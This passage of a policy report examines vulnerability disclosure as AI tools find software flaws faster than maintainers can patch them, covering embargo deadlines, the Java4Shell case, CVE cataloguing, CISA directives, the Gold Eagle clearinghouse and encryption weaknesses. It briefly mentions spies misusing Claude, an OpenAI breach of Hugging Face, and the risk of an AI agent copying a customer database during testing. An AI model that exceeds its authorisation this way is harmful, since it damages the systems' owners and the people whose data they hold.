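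The main opponent in the thread was a sender called ROI AI, which had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack. ROI AI (2026) argued that publishing reports helps attackers and puts maintainers under more time pressure. It also doubted that duplicates were common and said they were useful when they occurred, because a flaw that several people find deserves priority. It later said it was using language models to search public bug reports and code reviews for security details that engineers had accidentally disclosed. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, concluded that ROI AI's messages were machine-generated and stopped assuming good faith. Even so, attackers can run the same searches, and they will have more to find if a project moves its security discussions into the open.

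There is good evidence that different groups are now finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's earlier review of Anthropic's ledger identified several flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company AISLE had also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. The number of duplicates marked in the ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the duplicates may have accumulated over a longer period. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but has not given a rate.

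Collisions between defenders don't show how often attackers find the same flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. This fits Mosk's finding that attackers mostly ignored the additional flaws that Glasswing firms published. However, attacks on obscure software may go unnoticed.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently finds a given flaw. The chance that one finds it is 27% during a 90-day embargo (1 − 0.9³) and 10% during a 30-day embargo. But if the flaw is published on day 30 with no patch ready, the chance that attackers know about it rises to 100%. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a reason to fix flaws sooner, but it justifies publishing them sooner only if the deadline makes the maker work faster or if users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the vulnerable feature.

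Curl's rule is sensible for projects that receive too many reports. Attackers have little use for most low-severity flaws, so keeping them secret takes more work than the small reduction in risk justifies. Projects should reserve the private channel for flaws that would let someone take over a machine, and end the embargo as soon as they have evidence that others know about the flaw.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

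CVE-2026-114938, nicknamed Java4Shell, tested the process on Java, a programming language used in much of the economy, including banking, aviation and telecommunications. The flaw was in the code that Java uses on some recent Intel and AMD processors to decode Base64, a way of writing data as text. Malformed text could make the program overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who arranged that memory carefully could take control of a server without a password.

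Quang Luong of the security group Calif found the flaw in an hour with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had a working exploit two hours later. The AI cost less than $200, according to Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Between October and mid-November | Discovery and report | Calif turns to Java after publishing flaws in PHP, another programming language, and reports what it finds |
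| 17 November, before the patch | Leak | Calif says that news of the flaw has leaked and promises details once Oracle releases a patch; the public CVE entry is still empty |
| 17 November, afternoon | Confirmation, patch and publication | Oracle, which leads Java's development, and the open-source project OpenJDK release advisories and fixes; Calif publishes its account |
| 17 November, evening | Warning | CISA urges organisations to patch immediately |
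| 19 November | First attempts | Security companies see attackers trying to use the flaw, with no confirmed success |
| 30 November | Aftermath | The security company CrowdSec still sees no mass exploitation |

Calif began looking at Java only after its October announcement about PHP, so the flaw stayed private for less than seven weeks and a 90-day deadline would not have mattered. The leak mattered because, for part of 17 November, defenders knew that Java had a serious flaw but not which systems were at risk. The Hacker News could not confirm in *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today as Critical OpenJDK RCE* (2026) that the flaw was among those Oracle planned to fix that day.

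Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that Calif published its technical account on the day of the patch but withheld the details of its exploits for particular products. This was a reasonable compromise because administrators could check whether their servers had the affected processors and Java versions, while attackers still had to adapt the method to each product.

Oracle's patch did not fix every affected product, because many contain their own copy of Java. CISA told organisations to look for those copies too, starting with systems that face the internet (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). Two days after the patch, Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers were still working on fixes (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*). A longer embargo that included the main suppliers might have let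 them publish fixes on the same day as Oracle, but word of the flaw had already leaked from a smaller group.

CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) describes the flaw as much harder to exploit than its reputation suggests, so the disclosure process does not deserve credit for the quiet fortnight that followed. An equally common flaw with one exploit that worked everywhere could have done serious damage while suppliers were still preparing their updates.

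### Shorter or longer deadlines

On 16 November, the day before the Java patch, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws it reports. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: AI can help write fixes, and other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
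| Publication of high or critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply: involve an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

A maker that is close to a fix can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. The deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed. Some makers have already missed the old deadline, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days before it publishes the serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago.

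Thirty days may be too short for some flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only flaws that makers had already fixed, 75 out of 530 at the time, so it leaves out the slow cases. Anthropic will also publish full details 30 days after a patch. Organisations take a median of 43 days to finish patching flaws that attackers are known to use, so at least half of organisations could still be exposed when the details come out.

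Shorter disclosure deadlines would benefit customers of large software companies, which have paid staff and can send out updates automatically. Volunteers who maintain software would be worse off, as would people who use abandoned software or equipment that is hard to update. Longer deadlines would give makers and hospitals more time to prepare, but would leave users exposed for longer if an attacker found the flaw independently.

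Congress should not set a single disclosure deadline in law, because the right deadline depends on who maintains the software and how fast updates reach users. CISA could instead publish default deadlines for the disclosures it helps coordinate. These might be 30 days for serious flaws in commercial software that updates itself, and up to 90 days for those in volunteer projects and industrial equipment. CISA should also ask AI companies to report how many flaws they publish without a patch. If that number rises sharply in 2027, Anthropic's deadlines are too short.

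### Sending patches, and sending fewer reports

Many maintainers want finders to include a proposed patch. On the oss-security list, Lucas Holt said that anyone who publicly discloses an AI-found flaw should at least use the AI to write a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to including a patch when its tools can produce one, and to labelling the patch's origin.

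A good patch saves the maintainer the work of designing the repair. But the maintainer still has to understand the code well enough to notice when a patch removes the symptom and leaves the flaw, or breaks a feature that the finder has never used. Projects with thorough automated tests would gain most, because they can reject many bad patches with little effort. Requiring a patch from everyone who reports a flaw would hurt independent researchers who can recognise a flaw but don't know the project well enough to repair it, and some would probably stop reporting. The requirement should therefore apply only to companies that search other people's code at scale. They have the resources to test the patch, and should also send a working demonstration of the flaw.

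Limits on the number of reports address the backlog more directly. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent open-source maintainers about 21 reports a day, while the maintainers released about three patches a day for flaws it had reported. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. The company says it agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch, but exempts flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the company's free scanning service, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up, as meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports.

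Limits on how many flaws finders report give maintainers time, but they leave users at risk from flaws that the maintainers don't know about. They also give attackers a reason to steal the finder's list of unreported flaws. One company's restraint does little for a project that also receives reports from ten other companies and hundreds of individuals. A legal cap on reports would be worse, because a researcher who had reached it couldn't report a dangerous flaw. Finders should send the most serious flaws first, combine those that share a cause, and pay for more review before they pay for more searching.

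Careful review seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for open-source flaws that checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The comparison favors the smaller effort, which doesn't have to handle thousands of findings, but a maintainer who trusts the sender has good reason to deal with a report quickly.

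### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no exception for security research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people who test systems in good faith to make them safer. A later administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop states from prosecuting or companies from suing. A 2020 CISA directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish rules for outside researchers, and the agencies promise not to pursue people who make a good-faith effort to follow those rules. Private companies can make the same promise but don't have to.

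A safe harbour in the statute would give researchers a defence against criminal charges and civil claims. It would be more useful for research on websites, cloud services and connected devices, which requires testing someone else's computer. An AI agent could easily do harm in such tests, for example by copying a customer database to prove that it can. The safe harbour would matter little for most of the Glasswing findings, because researchers can test open-source programs on their own computers without breaking into anyone's system.

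A safe harbour would help independent researchers and the customers of insecure services. It would hurt companies that use legal threats to suppress embarrassing reports, and make it harder to prosecute intruders who say they were only testing. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 gave it that excuse. Congress could limit the abuse by protecting only people who stay away from data they don't need, stop once they have confirmed the flaw, report it promptly and ask for no payment in return for silence. Anyone using an AI agent should also have to restrict it to named systems, supervise it and keep its logs. OpenAI could not have used such a defence for the July breach, because nobody was trying to improve Hugging Face's security.

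### Paying maintainers

Cyber Daily reports that Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models under Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Recipients can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay maintainers for their time. If the donations were split evenly among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, each would get less than $6,000.

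Public money could make a large difference at a modest cost. For $40 million a year, the government could fund 200 engineers at $200,000 each. If each flaw took an engineer two full weeks, they could repair about 4,600 a year, allowing for holidays, which is close to the number of Glasswing reports that still had no known patch in November. The estimate is crude because two weeks was the average time to a patch, not the amount of work involved, and not every report needs a patch.

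How the government pays would matter as much as the amount. Rewarding each reported flaw would attract more reports, as it did for curl. Outside engineers can prepare patches, but someone who knows the project has to approve them, so part of the money should pay existing maintainers for their time. Maintainers also have reason to be careful about offers of help. In 2024 a developer discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression program common on Linux, had spent about two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer and then inserted a backdoor.

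Taxpayers would bear the cost, while everyone who uses the software would benefit, including profitable companies that now pay nothing for it. Congress could recover some of the cost by requiring large federal software suppliers to contribute money or engineering time to the open-source projects in their products. Some volunteers won't want a government contract, and many important maintainers live abroad. Grants through an independent foundation, with few conditions and no requirement to hand over unpublished flaws, would reach more of them. Gold Eagle's records could help direct the money to the projects with the most serious unrepaired flaws, provided the foundation judges projects by patches released rather than reports received.

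## Cataloguing and ranking vulnerabilities

Each patch that a maintainer releases creates work for the organisations that have to install it. A hospital with 5,000 devices and three technicians can't install every patch on the day it comes out, so it needs to know which flaws affect its equipment and which of those attackers are using. Much of the world looks this up in catalogues that the US government funds, and AI is adding entries faster than people can analyse them.

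### How a flaw gets a CVE number

CVE numbers show when two security companies are warning about the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operates the CVE programme under a contract with CISA. Several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, can issue numbers for flaws in their own products. A researcher who finds a flaw that none of them covers can ask MITRE or a coordinator for a number.

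Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how CISA coordinates a disclosure. An analyst agrees a timetable that leaves customers time to install the fix, and drafts an advisory for the researcher and the maker to review. CISA then publishes the advisory and submits a record to the CVE programme. The CVE number can be assigned at any point in the process, which is how Java4Shell could have a number but an empty public entry on the morning the news leaked.

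The CVE programme published 48,185 entries for 2025, about 132 a day. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicted at mid-year that the total for 2026 would be about 66,000, or 181 a day, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The serial numbers can't be used to count entries, because organisations reserve them in blocks and leave some unused. CVE-2026-114938, for example, was not the 114,938th flaw of the year.

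AI explains only part of the growth. FIRST's forecasters also cite organisations clearing old backlogs, more open-source projects publishing advisories through GitHub, and the amount of software in the world. Some of the new entries describe flaws that had existed for years in programs nobody had examined closely.

The CVE programme nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its contract to run it would expire the next day. CISA then extended the contract by 11 months. The scare encouraged alternatives. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month, and some CVE board members set up a foundation that could take over the programme. A backup is useful, but if several systems number flaws independently, a hospital's software has to work out which entries describe the same flaw. Congress could remove the main reason for the alternatives by giving the programme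 its own multi-year budget line.

### What NIST no longer analyses

A CVE entry may contain little more than a description and a link. NIST's analysts used to add three things to nearly every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD): a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of programming error, and the affected products' names in a standard machine-readable form. The names matter most to a small organisation, because its scanning software compares them with a list of the products the organisation has installed.

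NIST fell behind in 2024 and never fully caught up. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in "critical software", a category from a 2021 executive order that includes operating systems, browsers and firewalls. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis unless somebody asks. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the flaw's identifying number has supplied one.

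The decision is defensible, because attackers never use most flaws and NIST could not hire analysts as fast as AI finds bugs. But the priorities follow the federal government's needs. If a company sells a billing program only to small water utilities, a new flaw in it would meet none of the three tests until somebody had used it in an attack. The utilities' scanners might therefore miss the flaw when a patch would help most. Software makers can also be tempted to underrate flaws in their own products, and NIST's independent score was a check on that.

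CISA fills some of the gap. For every CVE entry, it publishes whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control they would gain. This information helps a utility that already knows it has the affected product. To help utilities that don't know, the government could require its software suppliers to include machine-readable product names whenever they issue a CVE number. A supplier can do this in minutes because it knows its own version numbers, while a NIST analyst has to look them up.

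### More flaws, the same number of attacks?

FIRST's forecasters argue that the number of dangerous flaws has stayed largely flat while total disclosures have risen. According to APNIC, the forecasters use two measures of danger. One is a listing in the KEV catalogue. The other is a probability of attack above 10% under EPSS, a statistical model that predicts which flaws attackers will use in the next 30 days.

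Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Garrity and Mosk both found that the number of flaws attacked soon after publication had barely changed. If FIRST's forecast is right, makers published about 33,000 flaws in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck added 495 to its catalogue of exploited flaws, or roughly one for every 67 published. Some of those 495 were older flaws. A technician who patches at random will therefore spend nearly all of her time on flaws that aren't known to have been exploited.

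The claim is sound for attacks detected up to the middle of 2026, but weaker as a forecast. Garrity found a median gap of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of attack, so many flaws published in the autumn have not had time to appear in the catalogues. EPSS is trained on past attacks and may be slow to reflect a change in which flaws attackers choose. Catalogues also depend on security companies that watch large customers more closely than small ones. If AI agents began attacking obscure programs at small utilities, the count could stay flat for months. Harm can also rise while the number of exploited flaws stays steady, if attackers use each flaw against more victims.

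### From an entry to a deadline

CISA started the KEV catalogue in 2021. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and defenders can take a clear action, such as installing a patch. On 18 August, for example, CISA (2026) added four flaws in products from Microsoft, Broadcom and Apple.

When CISA lists a vulnerability, federal civilian agencies must patch it by a deadline, because a statute lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives to them. In November, CISA listed flaws in Cisco's BroadWorks telephone software and an Openwave product and gave agencies until the 24th to patch them, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026).

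The first directive gave most listed flaws a deadline of two or three weeks, regardless of how the agency used the product. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued eight days after Executive Order 14409, replaces that with four questions: whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. CISA answers the last three, and each agency must answer the first for each of its machines.

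If the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is "total", the agency has three days to fix the flaw. A flaw whose answers indicate low risk can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. The rest fall in between, with deadlines of up to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency can get more time by taking a machine off the internet. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that the deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026 and that the three-day limit assumes a patch or another remedy already exists.

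In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already entered its systems, a step CISA calls forensic triage. CISA's guidance recommends the following schedule.

| Hours after the KEV listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the three-day deadline applies; call in the response team |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that a restart would erase, then install the patch |
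| 6–24 | Isolate affected machines without alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 | Look for stolen data, new accounts and movement to other machines |
| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

Installing a patch often means restarting the computer, which wipes its memory. An agency that patches before checking for intruders may fix the vulnerability while an intruder is already inside, and destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

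At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. He and CISA could both be right, because an agency with 10,000 open flaws would have 100 to fix within three days if 1% were urgent.

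Sorting flaws this way is clearly better than a uniform deadline because it moves technicians from the 60% to the 1%. Its main weakness is that it relies on evidence of past attacks. When Oracle patched Java4Shell, nobody had reported an attack, so the flaw could not have met all four tests, even on a server exposed to the internet. CISA told everyone to patch immediately anyway. CISA should keep doing so for flaws in very common software that meet the other three tests, since an AI agent may need only hours to turn a patch into an exploit.

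### Orders without penalties

Agencies are legally required to obey the directives, but many don't. In September the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on a different directive, which required agencies to adopt secure settings for cloud services such as email by June 2025. Of 102 agencies, 88 missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*), and 78 still had not complied in February 2026. The settings they had skipped included requiring a second proof of identity at login and blocking outdated login methods.

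The count may exaggerate the danger, because an agency that missed one mandatory setting was counted as failing, the same as one that missed them all. It still suggests that agencies could struggle to meet the patching deadlines. They had six months to change settings in software they already owned, while the new directive may give them three days to repair a system that thousands of people are using. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply. SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 patching directive also had no penalty for lateness.

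Congress could have CISA publish each agency's record of meeting patching deadlines every quarter, leaving out the names of unpatched products, and have the White House budget office withhold approval for new technology projects from agencies that are persistently late. It could do this instead of imposing fines, which would only move money from one part of the government to another. Some agencies are late because they lack staff or have equipment that no longer gets patches, so an agency should be able to get an extension by isolating the machine and setting a date for replacing it.

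The directives don't cover national security systems, and they reach contractors only through their contracts. A coalition wants CISA to issue a directive for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and door locks in federal buildings. Starks (2026) reports in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors have found that agencies have not taken the steps already required to protect this technology.

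### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to handle the flaws that AI finds first, which are far more numerous than the already exploited ones in the KEV catalogue. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 42 days after the order.

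Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with CISA and the Defense Department. The government hasn't named the companies and open-source groups that take part. A senior official said the search for flaws would use commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

The Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) has been running since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), although some early press reports described it as a platform built for Gold Eagle. VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has helped researchers and software makers handle flaws since 1988. CISA already used VINCE for coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle adds software that sorts vulnerability reports before they reach VINCE.

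Suppose a bank and an AI company both scan the free image-reading program from the previous section and find the same flaw in the same week. Gold Eagle receives both reports, checks that the flaw is real and merges them. If the flaw meets CISA's conditions for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE. VINCE remains the agency's main tool from that point, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The volunteers who maintain the program get one message instead of two, and CERT/CC helps them agree on a date for the patch.

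CISA and CERT/CC already share a method that sorts flaws into levels of urgency without numerical scores, but at the end of July the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would set its priorities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* cites an official who said that engineers from industry and government would rank and fix flaws together, and that administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks.

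Someone who finds one flaw by ordinary means should still report it to the maker or through VINCE, which does not require an account. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that Gold Eagle does not replace companies' own disclosure programmes and is the wrong place to report an attack in progress.

### Is a clearinghouse worth having?

According to the launch announcement, Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws. The government does not appear to have since published how many flaws it received, how many were duplicates or how many were fixed.

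In August, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists about a vulnerability clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta, said that one which checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for one because the private sector was doing a great job. He said the government should instead rebuild CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of this work. The Linux Foundation, IBM with Red Hat, and the security company Chainguard have each started similar projects.

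Removing duplicate reports would help maintainers, since duplicates are their main complaint. But Gold Eagle can merge only the reports it receives, and most finders will report flaws directly to the software's maker. Preventing duplicate scanning is even less promising, because researchers abroad will scan whatever they like. Moussouris thinks it is more realistic to stop federal agencies from scanning the same code. Dan Lorenc, who leads Chainguard, thinks the government can help most by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Unlike volunteer maintainers, government agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

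A shortage of analysts could undo all of this. Moussouris said CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned reports could wait weeks or months. If a report spent three weeks in a federal queue, the maintainer would have nine days left under Anthropic's coming 30-day deadline. Finders should therefore never have to wait for Gold Eagle before telling the maintainer.

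Companies may also hesitate to take part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies share security vulnerabilities, but K&L Gates doubts that sending one to a university's platform necessarily counts as sharing it with the government. Treasury and CISA could settle this by naming Gold Eagle as an official channel under the law. But they can't stop the law from lapsing again, and a White House official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

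Treasury is an odd choice to lead this work. It knows the banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, but researchers and maintainers have spent decades working with CERT/CC and CISA. The Defense Department sponsors Carnegie Mellon's institute, so Treasury needs special authority to give it work. CISA would be the more natural manager once it has the staff. But changing the lead now would cause delay, and the White House is already reorganising its cyber offices after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

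Gold Eagle would do the most good by focusing on the few flaws that affect many products or critical infrastructure and that no single maker can fix. Treasury should publish how many reports arrive, how many are new, and how long each takes to reach a maintainer and then result in a patch. It also needs the same figures from before the launch, because without them nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse made a difference.

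### Should makers have to report exploited flaws?

Gold Eagle is voluntary, and no general federal law requires software companies to tell the government when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required this since 11 September 2026 for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

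American companies that sell in Europe have to comply. European officials may therefore learn before CISA does that somebody is attacking an American product.

An early warning is useful even without a patch. During the nine days a maker typically takes to fix a flaw under attack, CISA could tell hospitals to switch off the affected feature or watch for signs of the attack. Victims will eventually report similar facts under CIRCIA, but a maker often hears from several victims at once and knows which versions are affected.

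The objection is that a government holding a list of unpatched flaws will let it be stolen or use the flaws in its own attacks. Both dangers are real. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes recent intrusions into systems at the FBI, the CIA and Treasury's financial crimes unit. Since 2021, China has required technology makers to report flaws to its government within 48 hours, and in 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days.

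The size of the list depends on what makers have to report. Of the 495 flaws in Garrity's half-year of data, 23% were under attack on or before the day of publication, or about 230 a year. If each went unpatched for 34 days, the mean in *Zero Day Attacks*, the government would hold about 21 at any time (230 × 34 ÷ 365). This estimate excludes attacks that nobody has noticed, which makers couldn't report anyway. At least one attacker would already know about each flaw on the list, so a thief would gain much less from it than from Gold Eagle's store or Anthropic's, which contain flaws that nobody is yet exploiting.

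There is therefore a good case for requiring companies to report exploited flaws, but a poor one for requiring them to report every serious flaw. Congress could require makers to tell CISA about exploited flaws within 24 hours and let them submit a copy of the EU form. The report should name the product, the affected versions and any workaround, but leave out the exploit. CISA should delete the sensitive details once a patch is out, and the law should forbid agencies from using reports for spying or hacking. Volunteers who maintain free software should be exempt. Large companies would have little extra work, since most of them already report to the EU. A small maker that sells only in the United States would have to set up a contact and a procedure, even though it may never have an exploited flaw to report.

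### When agencies keep a flaw

US intelligence agencies also find flaws themselves, or buy them, and use some to spy. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to disclose. The process is based on White House policy, and the government published its rules in 2017.

An agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the NSA administers. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the finder's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they disagree, they have about a week to negotiate before a board votes. The board has members from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could yield and how disclosure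 would affect American companies. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council's staff. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reviews that decision every year.

The best-known failure predates the published rules. For years, the NSA used an exploit called EternalBlue, which relied on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to cripple computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The patch had been available for two months by then, so slow installation was partly to blame.

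Outsiders can't judge whether the process now works. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It has not said how many it still holds, so the 39 could be nearly all of the flaws it had or a small fraction. Flaws that agencies receive under confidentiality agreements can be exempt from the process.

AI weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret, which has always depended on nobody else finding them. Makers and researchers are now discovering the same flaws. A flaw that an agency could once expect to use for years may now last months, which lowers its value for spying and raises the risk to Americans in the meantime. Annual review is therefore too slow. The board should review each flaw it keeps every three months and whenever a much stronger model comes out.

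Gold Eagle makes the question more pressing, because the NSA advises on it and it searches for flaws as well as receiving reports of them. The government hasn't said whether any flaws Gold Eagle finds go through the equities process. If companies suspect that they do, many will stop sending reports. The president could prevent this with one sentence in an order, requiring that every flaw Gold Eagle receives or finds be reported to the maker of the affected product.

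### Weaknesses in encryption standards

All of these arrangements are designed for flaws that someone can patch. A weakness in an encryption standard affects every product that follows the standard, and fully fixing it requires replacing the underlying algorithm. The CVE programme can assign an identifier to a weak algorithm, but there is no patch for the entry to list.

Replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm is slow. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a widely used method for verifying files and signatures, was weaker than its designers had intended. Others produced a practical attack in 2017, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Someone must write a new standard, programmers must build it into shared libraries, manufacturers must ship it, and owners must replace old keys and sometimes old machines. Replacement also can't protect encrypted data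 that a spy has already copied.

AI found several weaknesses in late 2026, including two in RSA with 1024-bit keys that Google DeepMind announced in early November. Its agents found them with guidance from human experts. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. One weakness lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. More than a decade ago, NIST told agencies to stop signing with keys this short, so the victims would be people with old equipment.

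On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main replacements for RSA. A large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, would break RSA, but lattice methods are supposed to resist one. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the methods' security depends on how hard it is to find certain short paths through it. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra mathematical structure. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than polynomial time but much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

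A much faster attack can sound alarming but need not be an emergency. Suppose the best known attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and somebody finds one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*). At *n* = 1,024, the work falls from 2^1024 steps to 2^100, which is about a million trillion trillion and still far too many for any computer. The danger is that other researchers will improve the method.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two lattice standards that NIST published in 2024 for exchanging keys and signing data. The group expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

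Agencies should continue moving to the new standards, because the older methods have a known weakness against quantum computers and the newer ones so far do not. But the government should not rely on lattice-based methods alone. NIST has already standardised a signature method that does not use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM called HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. NIST should finish standardising HQC quickly. Agencies should buy products that let them change the encryption method through a software update, so that another discovery does not force them to replace the hardware. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new standards would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, and having to repeat the move would waste much of that.

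A second set of discoveries is harder to handle because it is secret. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of unpublished findings about encryption now in use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these findings were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

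Secrecy gives banks and software makers time to prepare, and publishing an attack on a widely used method could do great harm. Yet an organisation that doesn't know which method is weak can't decide which of its systems to change first. Other AI companies can search for the same result, and intelligence agencies might want to use it first. NIST has reason to be careful, because in 2014 it withdrew a random number generator from its standards after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

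A fixed 30- or 90-day embargo is too short for a repair that takes years. It would be better for NIST and its foreign counterparts to keep a standing panel of independent cryptographers, including members from outside the intelligence agencies. An AI company that found a serious weakness would take it to the panel first. Within a few weeks, the panel would name the affected methods and key sizes and recommend substitutes, but withhold the working attack until the most important systems had changed. Naming the methods would give attackers a hint about where to look, but it would also let a hospital start with the systems at risk.

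## Helping small organisations defend themselves

A hospital that knows which of its systems are at risk still needs somebody to repair them, and many small organisations have nobody to do it. In a town of 2,000 people, one operator may test the water, repair the pumps and maintain the utility's computers. Faster warnings help her only if she has time to act on them or somebody else acts for her.

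### Why warnings go unused

*Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a training programme that the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, ran for water utilities. It reports that some utilities have only one employee and others leave all their computing to an outside firm.

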